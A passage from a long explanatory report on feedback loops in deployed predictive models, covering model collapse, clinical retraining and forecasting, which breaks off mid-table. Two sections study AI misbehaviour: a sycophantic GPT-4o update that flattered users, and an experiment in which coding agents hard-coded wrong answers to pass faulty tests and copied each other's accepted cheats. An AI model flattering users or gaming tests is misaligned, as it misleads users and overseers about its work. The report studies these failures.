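3. Compare the outcomes of the two groups, which shows whether using the model helps or harms.
4. Compare the model's accuracy in the two groups, which shows how much its use has changed its score.

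In the radiotherapy example, suppose the hospital keeps a random fifth of its 1,000 patients on the old policy. About 100 of that fifth have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of those 100 survive, compared with 20% of the 400 patients with fast-growing tumours under the new policy. Chance would typically move that gap by only about 5 percentage points, so the new policy's harm would be clear. The model's AUC would be 0.60 among patients on the old policy and 0.71 among the rest.

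Doctors who see some patients' scores might treat other patients differently too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some caregivers get the model and others don't. This takes more patients, because those with the same caregiver tend to have similar outcomes. If each caregiver has 50 patients and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.02, the trial needs

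1 + 49 × 0.02 ≈ 2

times as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

The ethical problem is that one group gets worse care, and nobody knows in advance which one. If doctors already have strong evidence that a warning saves lives, withholding it is hard to defend. Balcarcel and colleagues also warn that trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. For a lender, the untouched group is the people it approves without using the model. These loans can lead to heavy losses, as Monedo's random loans in Spain did.

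### Adding small random noise

In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2014) proposed a test for feedback that slightly changes every prediction without withholding predictions from anyone. They tried it on a predictive system in a search engine.

If the model's prediction for case i is ŷᵢ, the organisation publishes ŷᵢ + νᵢ, where νᵢ is random noise with an average of zero. It records the noise and waits until the model makes its next prediction for the same case, ŷᵢ′. It then fits the regression

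ŷᵢ′ = a + bνᵢ + eᵢ,

where eᵢ covers everything else that affects the next prediction. The estimate of b is

b̂ = Σ(νᵢ − ν̄)(ŷᵢ′ − ȳ′) / Σ(νᵢ − ν̄)²,

with ν̄ and ȳ′ as the averages of the noise and the next predictions. Without feedback, b is zero, because a random number that nobody acted on can't affect later data. If b is 0.5, half of any change to a published prediction comes back in the next one.

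The standard error of the estimate is roughly s/(σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the next predictions, σ is that of the noise and n is the number of cases. Suppose a video site makes predictions for 10,000 videos, s is 5 minutes and σ is half a minute. The standard error is then

5 / (0.5 × √10,000) = 0.1,

so feedback of 0.5 would be easy to detect. With half as much noise, the site would need four times as many videos for the same precision.

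This version assumes that feedback is proportional to the prediction, but Wager and colleagues also extend the method to curved relationships. It can mislead if cases affect one another. For example, if promoting one video takes viewers from another, the regression may show strong feedback for individual videos even though total viewing hardly changes.

Adding noise to predictions usually costs little money, because they become only slightly less accurate. How serious the ethical problem is depends on what people do with the predictions. At the ECMO threshold of 10%, noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point would give a patient with a 9% prediction about a 16% chance of getting the machine, and a patient with an 11% prediction the same chance of losing it. The test detects feedback through patients like these, so the hospital can't get this information without letting chance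 decide some patients' treatment. A patient with a 3% prediction would almost never cross the threshold, so the test would reveal little about such patients.

### Random exploration with recorded probabilities

A system that chooses between actions can sometimes pick one at random and record how likely that choice was. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft service that does this. For each decision it stores the situation x, the action a, the reward r (such as 1 for a click) and the probability p of choosing that action. The company can then estimate how well a different rule π would have done over N decisions:

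(1/N) Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} rₜ/pₜ.

The term 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} is 1 if the rule would have chosen the recorded action and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p compensates for how rarely the system took some actions.

Suppose a news site gives its top slot to a politics article 90% of the time and a sports article 10% of the time. In 10,000 visits, the politics article gets 450 clicks and the sports article gets 80. Politics looks far more popular, but the estimated click rate for always showing sports is

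(80 / 0.1) / 10,000 = 8%,

compared with (450 / 0.9) / 10,000 = 5% for always showing politics. If the site had never shown sports, it couldn't have found this out, however many visits it recorded.

One set of records can test many rules, including rules devised after the data was collected. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a company could compare a billion rules with the data needed for 21 ordinary A/B tests, which run each alternative on live users. But the recorded probabilities must apply to the choices people saw. Editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, sometimes locked an article in place, and the estimates would be wrong if the log paired the editor's choice with the algorithm's probability.

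MSN chose an article at random for 33% of the decisions about its most prominent slot. Random choices lose some clicks in the short term, but the service as a whole raised the click rate in one part of the page by more than 25% over two weeks compared with the editors' ordering. The random choices raised little ethical concern because editors had already approved every article. Choosing at random between a life-saving treatment and none would be unacceptable. The method also assumes that today's choice doesn't affect how people behave later, so a company that wants to measure slow changes in taste still needs a group of users it leaves untouched for a long time.

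### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any loops that occur. The article doesn't require a randomised test or specify how strong a loop must be before a developer has to act.

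The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary music and video recommenders aren't on the high-risk list. The list's law-enforcement entries mainly concern assessments of individuals, so they may not cover software that scores places, such as PredPol.

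The Act's requirement on feedback loops also covers only systems that keep learning. The radiotherapy model causes harm without retraining, so a hospital could use a fixed version without triggering that requirement. The Act's other rules for high-risk systems could still apply.

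## Do language models degrade when they learn from AI-written text and user ratings?

A chatbot's output can affect later chatbots in two ways. People publish AI-written text on the web, where developers collect it for training. Users also rate the answers they get, and developers use the ratings to train the next version. Teams of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have a shorter feedback loop, because one agent's work can go straight into another's prompt.

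Most research on the first loop concerns model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in generative models trained repeatedly on generated data.

### Model collapse with one bell curve

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of n people, fits a normal distribution (a bell curve), draws n imaginary heights from it, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Fitting a curve means calculating the mean m and the variance v:

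m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)².

Because m comes from the same n heights, it lies closer to them than the true mean does, so v tends to be slightly too small. On average, it is the true variance multiplied by 1 − 1/n. The shortfall recurs every round. With n = 100, the average share of the original variance left after 100 rounds is

(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 37%.

Rare heights disappear first. If the mean hasn't moved, heights more than one original standard deviation above it become about a third as common, while those more than three above it go from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 3 million.

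The 37% is an average over many repetitions of the whole process, and a few repetitions with unusually large variance pull it up. A typical repetition keeps about 13% of the starting variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do, stops the average from shrinking, but a typical repetition still ends with about 36%. Random ups and downs cause this remaining loss, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

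Words and facts can vanish. If an expression appears once per sample on average, a given sample has about a 37% chance of missing it, whether the sample has a hundred sentences or a trillion. A model that simply copies the frequencies in that sample gives the expression a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it from generated text. If the expression appears ten times per sample on average, the chance of losing it in one round is about 0.005%.

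### The first prominent result

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia text. The model then read each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that text and wrote the next 64, producing a new collection of the same size. They trained the next generation on that collection, continued to the ninth generation, and ran the whole experiment five times.

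The researchers measured perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, they still learned part of the task but performed worse. The paper describes this loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean an increase of that size or a change between those two values. The loss was minor when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data for each generation. However, they also trained these models for twice as many passes over the data, which may explain part of the improvement.

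Later generations produced a larger share of sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. They also produced some sequences that the first model would never have produced, because errors had accumulated. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

The models generated text by searching for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This probably added to the narrowing, because such a search would favour common text even if the model were perfect.

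### Adding data instead of replacing it

In that experiment, new text replaced most or all of the old text each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, thought it more realistic to assume that generated text accumulates alongside all the existing text. They trained small language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch.

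When models trained only on the newest collection of generated stories, their error on held-out stories rose each round. When they trained on the earlier collections as well, the error stayed the same or fell. The extra data doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections made up entirely of newly generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of repeatedly training on generated text rather than the difference between human and AI writing.

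The researchers proved a similar result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each round's generated data contains fresh random noise, which shifts the next model. If the data are replaced, the shifts add up, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set. Its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

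1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds | Data replaced | Replaced by ever-larger generated sets | Added to all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data limits the damage but doesn't remove it. In an experiment with generated faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

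### Eight meanings of one term

Whether a bounded error counts as model collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented ones. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

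The bell curve has the same problem. Shumailov and colleagues proved that its expected distance from the original grows without limit when the variance formula divides by n − 1. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens because the mean moves a little at random each round, not because rare cases vanish. With n = 100, the mean is typically about one original standard deviation from its starting point after 100 rounds.

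Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic loss of performance in leading models, because developers keep real data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare material, but can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, so the two papers aren't independent. Other researchers, whom Schaeffer and colleagues cite, argue that mixing in real data doesn't generally solve the problem unless the share of AI-generated data shrinks to almost nothing. This can be consistent with the accumulation result, since an error can stop growing and still be higher than with real data alone.

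How long a collapse would take also matters. If a model only copies the frequencies in its data, the expected number of rounds until a single outcome remains is proportional to

number of samples × entropy,

where entropy measures the variety of the original data. Given about a quadrillion tokens of public text, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin. This is reassuring about common material but not about the rarest, which has the same 37% chance of disappearing in a single round however large the sample is.

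*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) is a theoretical study of networks in which models learn from one another. In these networks, a model collapses if any chain of data leads to it from a model with no stable source. A model can therefore train entirely on generated text without collapsing if the model that wrote the text has only stable sources.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

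*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl archive and corrects for the AI-text detector's errors. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year. It was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links, such as Yahoo and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central ones, which include small businesses and personal pages.

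In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed. That could explain the whole gap between the two studies only if the detector missed about three fifths of AI text, so the choice of pages probably matters too. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

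AI writing is more common among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these aren't a random subset. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the company Graphite found about half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-generated. That share has been flat since early 2025, but AI's share of the whole web can still rise as new articles join older human-written ones.

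Some websites consist almost entirely of AI-written text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 as mostly AI-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. Among sites that appeared in Bing's results for how-to questions in 2025, the figure was 13.6%. The 2025 and 2026 figures are lower bounds, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

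These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a leading model's training data, because developers select and filter what they collect. Developers could avoid the problem by using only archives from before ChatGPT, but the model would have no information about later events.

AI text can reduce the variety of online writing before any model retrains on it. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study of websites from 2022 to 2025 in which AI-generated texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones.

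### Does filtered synthetic data help?

Developers also deliberately generate training text, usually called synthetic data. They might have a model rewrite web pages more clearly or produce textbook-style explanations, then filter out the poor results. Filtering brings in information from outside the loop if it uses evidence that the generating model doesn't have. For example, a program can run generated code and reject any that fails, regardless of what the model predicted.

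*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses filters for synthetic data mathematically in the case of linear regression. In this setting, training on filtered data can improve the next model in the short term, but the benefit depends on the amount of data, how strict the filter is and whether it is biased.

Suppose 10% of generated sentences use an unusual style, and a filter accepts 90% of ordinary sentences but only 30% of unusual ones. The unusual share of the accepted sentences is

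(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%.

If the next model reproduces that share of text in the unusual style and its output goes through the same filter, the share falls to 1.2%. The filter may also remove many bad sentences, so average quality could rise while the unusual style disappears.

The experimental evidence favours moderate amounts of synthetic data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested training mixtures containing up to 50% synthetic data on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Modest shares worked well. The safe share depended on the task and grew with the logarithm of model size, rising by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The paper acknowledges that training only on a model's own output, round after round, eventually fails.

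Large experiments usually cover only one round of training on AI-written text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for instance, compares different mixtures of natural text, rewritten pages and generated textbooks, but doesn't train a second generation of models on the output of the first. Such a test can show whether a mixture is useful now, but not whether small losses build up over ten generations.

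Leading models have become much more capable while AI-written text has spread across the web, so the text hasn't caused the catastrophic decline some people predicted. But models could have become worse at handling rare dialects or recalling obscure facts even as they improved on average. Developers would have to test for this separately, using human-written material.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

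The feedback loop through user ratings can change a model's behaviour in a single update. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

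OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

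An invented example shows how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, the total scores are

0.9 − 0.3w for the frank answer and 0.7 + 0.2w for the flattering one.

The frank answer scores higher as long as the weight w is below 0.4. Just above 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, so training starts to favour it. A small change in w can therefore cause a large change in the model's behaviour.

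The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so it had the same weakness as the training, because a flattering model does well on both if people approve of flattery. User approval is a proxy label for a good answer, much as medical spending was a proxy for illness.

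Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' impressions and launched the update.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

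Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes.

OpenAI's account is strong evidence of how its tests failed, since the company was describing its own mistake. It is weaker evidence of why the model became sycophantic, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report what would have happened without the ratings signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The case covers only one update, so it doesn't show what many rounds of training on ratings would do. Repeated training could settle into a stable state in which users keep approving of a model that gives them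 bad advice.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share their work, behaviour can spread without any retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

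Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, each marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if not. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Much of the increase came from a sentence in the instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Among single agents with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

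When the record contained a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this, just as testing one robotaxi at one dark junction did not reveal the traffic jam.

Rejecting the cheat only partly helped. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission, since changing only the label changed the result. But even a cheat labeled as rejected showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which every honest program failed.

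Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

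Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked an earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. This is what we would expect if the behaviour came from the prompt, since the models' parameters never changed.

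Results also differed between models. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 17% and 58% of the time, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work.

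Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but the experiments didn't test it.

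## When does repairing one of these failures make another worse?

OpenAI added user ratings to GPT-4o's training to improve its answers, and later believed that this had weakened the signal that was limiting sycophancy. Retraining a predictive model to correct for drift can start a feedback loop. Deleting an extreme year from the model's data can make its forecasts steadier in normal times but leave it unprepared for the next crisis.

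### Retraining on the model's mistakes

Hospitals update clinical models to keep up with drift, but Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that updates bring new risks. One reason is that updates use recent records, which the model may already have affected.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies models that learn from their own self-fulfilling mistakes. For example, a model might wrongly predict that an intensive care patient will die, leading doctors to switch the patient to palliative care.

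If 900 of 1,000 patients would survive and the model wrongly flags 10% of them, this could add 90 deaths. The hospital would see 810 survivors. If it knew the 10% rate from tests before launch, it could work out the number of extra deaths:

810 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.1) = 90.

It still couldn't identify which deaths these were. A silent trial, in which the model runs but doctors don't see its predictions, can't reveal the problem because the predictions don't affect treatment.

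Adam and colleagues simulated this with about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital stays in Boston. They trained models to predict death within 48 hours. For each later year, they changed the label of every survivor the current model had flagged, retrained the model on the altered records and tested it on the following year's patients.

The models got worse over time, and false alarms sped this up. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A more cautious threshold wrongly flagged 9% and gave better results in the long run. Frequent false alarms also harmed complex models more. A deep neural network beat logistic regression when labels were correct and data were plentiful, but it deteriorated much faster when labels were wrong, because it could more closely fit the survivors mislabeled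 as deaths.

Retraining only on recent data is a natural response to drift, but it made the feedback worse in a test on income data. Frequent updates did significantly more damage when the researchers discarded old records than when they kept them all. Records from before the launch dilute the model's errors, but keeping them also makes the model adapt more slowly if the world really has changed.

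Leaving out every patient the model had flagged worked best on the hospital data, but it also discards many of the patients whose records are most useful for training. Another method gave less weight to suspicious records, but it slowed learning even when there was no feedback to correct. Trying to pick out the false labels didn't work well. On a credit dataset, none of the three methods tested did better than chance.

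These results are a worst case, because every false alarm in the main simulations led to a death. Real doctors overrule some alarms, and patients can survive a bad decision. In simulations where only some errors changed the outcome, the model deteriorated less.

### Retraining on the model's successes

Correct alarms can also bias the data used for retraining, much as intensive care made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records. If alerts lead to treatment that saves patients, a retrained model will underestimate the risk those patients would face without treatment. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* analyses this problem, which arises because the old model's score influenced the outcomes used to fit the new model.

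Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effects of using predictive models in hospitals, with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In the first scenario, they divided intensive care data into ten periods and retrained a model that predicted deaths after each period, setting its threshold each time to catch 90% of deaths. Even when only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, one round of retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised the share of survivors with a false alarm from 56% to 73%. Performance then roughly levelled off.

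The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called safe died because staff paid them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The model catches 90 of them, and a 5% success rate saves four or five. At the original false-alarm rate, the model correctly calls about 400 patients safe, and neglect kills four of them. Neglect changes about as many labels as the model's successes do, so those successes may not explain the whole decline. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs a model even without neglect.

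In the second scenario, a model that predicted kidney injury damaged the training data for a new model that predicted death. Preventing a kidney injury can prevent a death, so the records no longer showed how dangerous the early symptoms were. The training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alerts worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's false-alarm rate was 46% instead of 37%. A developer could therefore face this problem even if they had never deployed a model themselves.

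The third scenario ran both models at once. When doctors acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other prediction could become out of date. If they acted on 75% of correct predictions, about 5,800 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 7,000 of the 23,053 mortality predictions became invalid. Recalculating every prediction after each change in treatment would fix this, but it requires new measurements each time.

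The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. In the first scenario, specificity (the share of survivors without a false alarm) fell by 9% to 39% after one round of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

Evidence from a working hospital suggests a smaller effect. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) examined CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They used surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert changed the outcome, then simulated retraining. Each round reduced the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up. In the simulation closest to the hospital's experience, an alert had a 10% chance of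 saving the patient, twice the lowest rate that Vaid and colleagues tried. The damage from retraining therefore depends heavily on the model and the hospital, and a hospital should estimate it from its own alerts.

Colacci and colleagues found that it might help to retrain a model without patients who had an alert but no bad outcome. Doing so can also distort the model's risk estimates. Suppose 100 similar patients get alerts, 40 would have died without treatment, and treatment saves four of them. Removing the 64 survivors leaves 36 patients, all of whom died, so the risk in the new data is 100% instead of 40%. The retrained model might still rank patients well, but its probabilities would be too high unless older data corrected them.

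A better record of what doctors did would allow a more selective correction. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording whether doctors act on each prediction, but note that a hospital with no system for doing this would have to stop using its model until it had one. They also tried adding an input to the model that showed which patients had received an intervention. The model relied too heavily on that input and did worse on later patients.

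### When a useful model seems to be failing

Even a hospital that never retrains has to decide whether its model still works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model raises 150 alerts and catches 60 of the 100. The table compares what the hospital would record if doctors ignored the alerts, if they acted on them, and if the model had really gotten worse.

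| | Share of alerts followed by deterioration | Share of recorded deteriorations with an alert | Deterioration among patients without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors ignore the alerts | 40% | 60% | 4.7% |
| Treatment saves half of the 60 | 20% | 43% | 4.7% |
| Treatment saves nine in ten | 4% | 13% | 4.7% |
| Model now catches only 30, and doctors ignore it | 20% | 30% | 8.2% |

The model scores lowest on the first two measures when it prevents 54 deteriorations. A monitor with a fixed minimum for either measure would retire it.

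The last column is more helpful. Ansari and colleagues show that acting on alerts doesn't affect this figure, provided the model influences care only through its alerts, so a hospital can track it without withholding the model from anyone. But the figure would also rise if patients became sicker overall, so it can't replace a full test.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented and adding them back. In the second row of the table, treatment saved 30 patients, so the corrected share of alerts that were right is

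(30 + 30) / 150 = 40%.

In their simulations, when the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded versions of the table's first two measures were off by about 65% and 40%. The corrected versions stayed close to the true values.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose the model has really declined, as in the last row, but the hospital wrongly assumes that treatment saved 30 people. The corrected figure is again 40%, which hides the decline. To avoid this, the hospital has to account for everything that affects both doctors' decisions to treat and patients' outcomes, and it can't test whether it has done so. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient.

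A random group without alerts would avoid that assumption, but it would mean withholding a tool that may by then be part of normal care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest building models that predict what would happen under each possible treatment. Such a model could predict that a patient has a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and neither prediction would become wrong because doctors acted on it. The best data for this come from randomised trials, which are expensive. Adding past treatment to an ordinary model is no substitute, because doctors treat sicker patients more often, so the model may wrongly predict that treatment increases risk.

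Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) report that there is much less agreement on what to monitor in these circumstances than on how to validate a model. Until that changes, a hospital should at least check how often staff follow the alerts before it blames a falling score on the model.

### Keeping or deleting the pandemic

A forecaster has to decide how to treat data from the COVID-19 lockdowns. Suppose an emergency department has five years of data, with about 3,000 visits in each of 57 ordinary months and 1,500 in each of three lockdown months. Ordinary months typically vary by 100 visits.

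If the hospital fits a bell curve to all 60 months, it forecasts 2,925 visits, which is too low for an ordinary month, with a 95% range of about 2,260 to 3,590. If it leaves out the lockdown months, it forecasts 3,000 visits, with a range of 2,800 to 3,200. The second forecast is much better in normal times, but it gives another month with 1,500 visits practically no chance of happening.

Lenza and Primiceri (2020) compared these choices early in the pandemic in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*. They used a vector autoregression, a model that forecasts several variables from the recent values of all of them. Their monthly data on American employment, consumption and prices ran from December 1988 to May 2020. In April 2020 alone, unemployment rose by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times its typical monthly change.

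When Lenza and Primiceri treated the pandemic months like any others, three months out of more than 30 years of data distorted their model enough to make its forecasts unreasonable. Dropping those months gave sensible estimates of how the variables usually affect one another. Diebold (2020) quotes a finding that also supports fitting forecasts to data up to the end of 2019. But Lenza and Primiceri found that the model fitted without the pandemic months greatly understated the uncertainty about the recovery.

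Their own method keeps the months but gives them less weight. The equation is

yₜ = C + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ,

where yₜ contains this month's values, C and the Bs are the relationships to estimate, and εₜ is an ordinary forecast error. The factor sₜ is 1 in normal times and larger in a crisis. The most likely values were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. Each month's squared error gets a weight of 1/sₜ², so April counts for 1/4,900 of a normal month.

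The method also assumes that the excess in sₜ shrinks by about a fifth each month. A year after May 2020, the model would still expect errors

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.8¹² ≈ 2.3

times as large as before the pandemic. This widens its forecasts, but in mid-2020 nobody had the data to check the rate of decline. The later journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says more cautiously that dropping the data "may underestimate uncertainty", where the first version had said "vastly underestimates".

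Because April 2020 has a weight of only 1/4,900, the model learns almost nothing from it about how an economy behaves in a crisis. The method still indicates that large errors can happen, which is useful to a central bank setting aside reserves, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the next crisis will do. To predict that, a model needs to learn from extreme cases, as the weather models trained without strong cyclones showed.

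Another option is to keep the unusual period in the data and label it. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) added an input that was 1 in any week with a lockdown and 0 otherwise. In principle, this lets a model learn the effect of lockdowns without changing its forecasts for normal weeks. The researchers knew the lockdown dates in hindsight but still found the sudden drop and recovery in load hard to capture. A forecaster working at the time would also have had to predict the lockdowns.

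Leaving pandemic data out of training doesn't guarantee good forecasts afterwards either. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) reports tests on 2022 data of models trained on pre-COVID-19 data. No single model was best. The researchers recommended retraining once enough new data existed, but they couldn't test that advice because they had only one year of post-pandemic data.

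### Fair at launch, unfair later

A bias correction can pass every test at launch and still change the population in a way that creates new inequality. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points and a default lowers it by 30. If the chance of default is d, the average change is

10(1 − d) − 30d = 10 − 40d,

which is negative when d is above 25%. A lender that tries to help a disadvantaged group by approving people with a 35% risk will lower their scores by an average of 4 points per loan. Some of them will then fail to qualify for the next one.

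*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for such effects before launch. A developer describes the system, a fairness measure and how decisions might change people's circumstances. Where the developer is unsure, for example about how much a default lowers a credit score, the tool tries several values. It simulates each combination repeatedly, because chance also affects the result, and then fits a regression to find which choices matter most.

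She and colleagues tried it on three systems:

| | Combinations tested | Unfairness at the start | Unfairness at the end | Most influential factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
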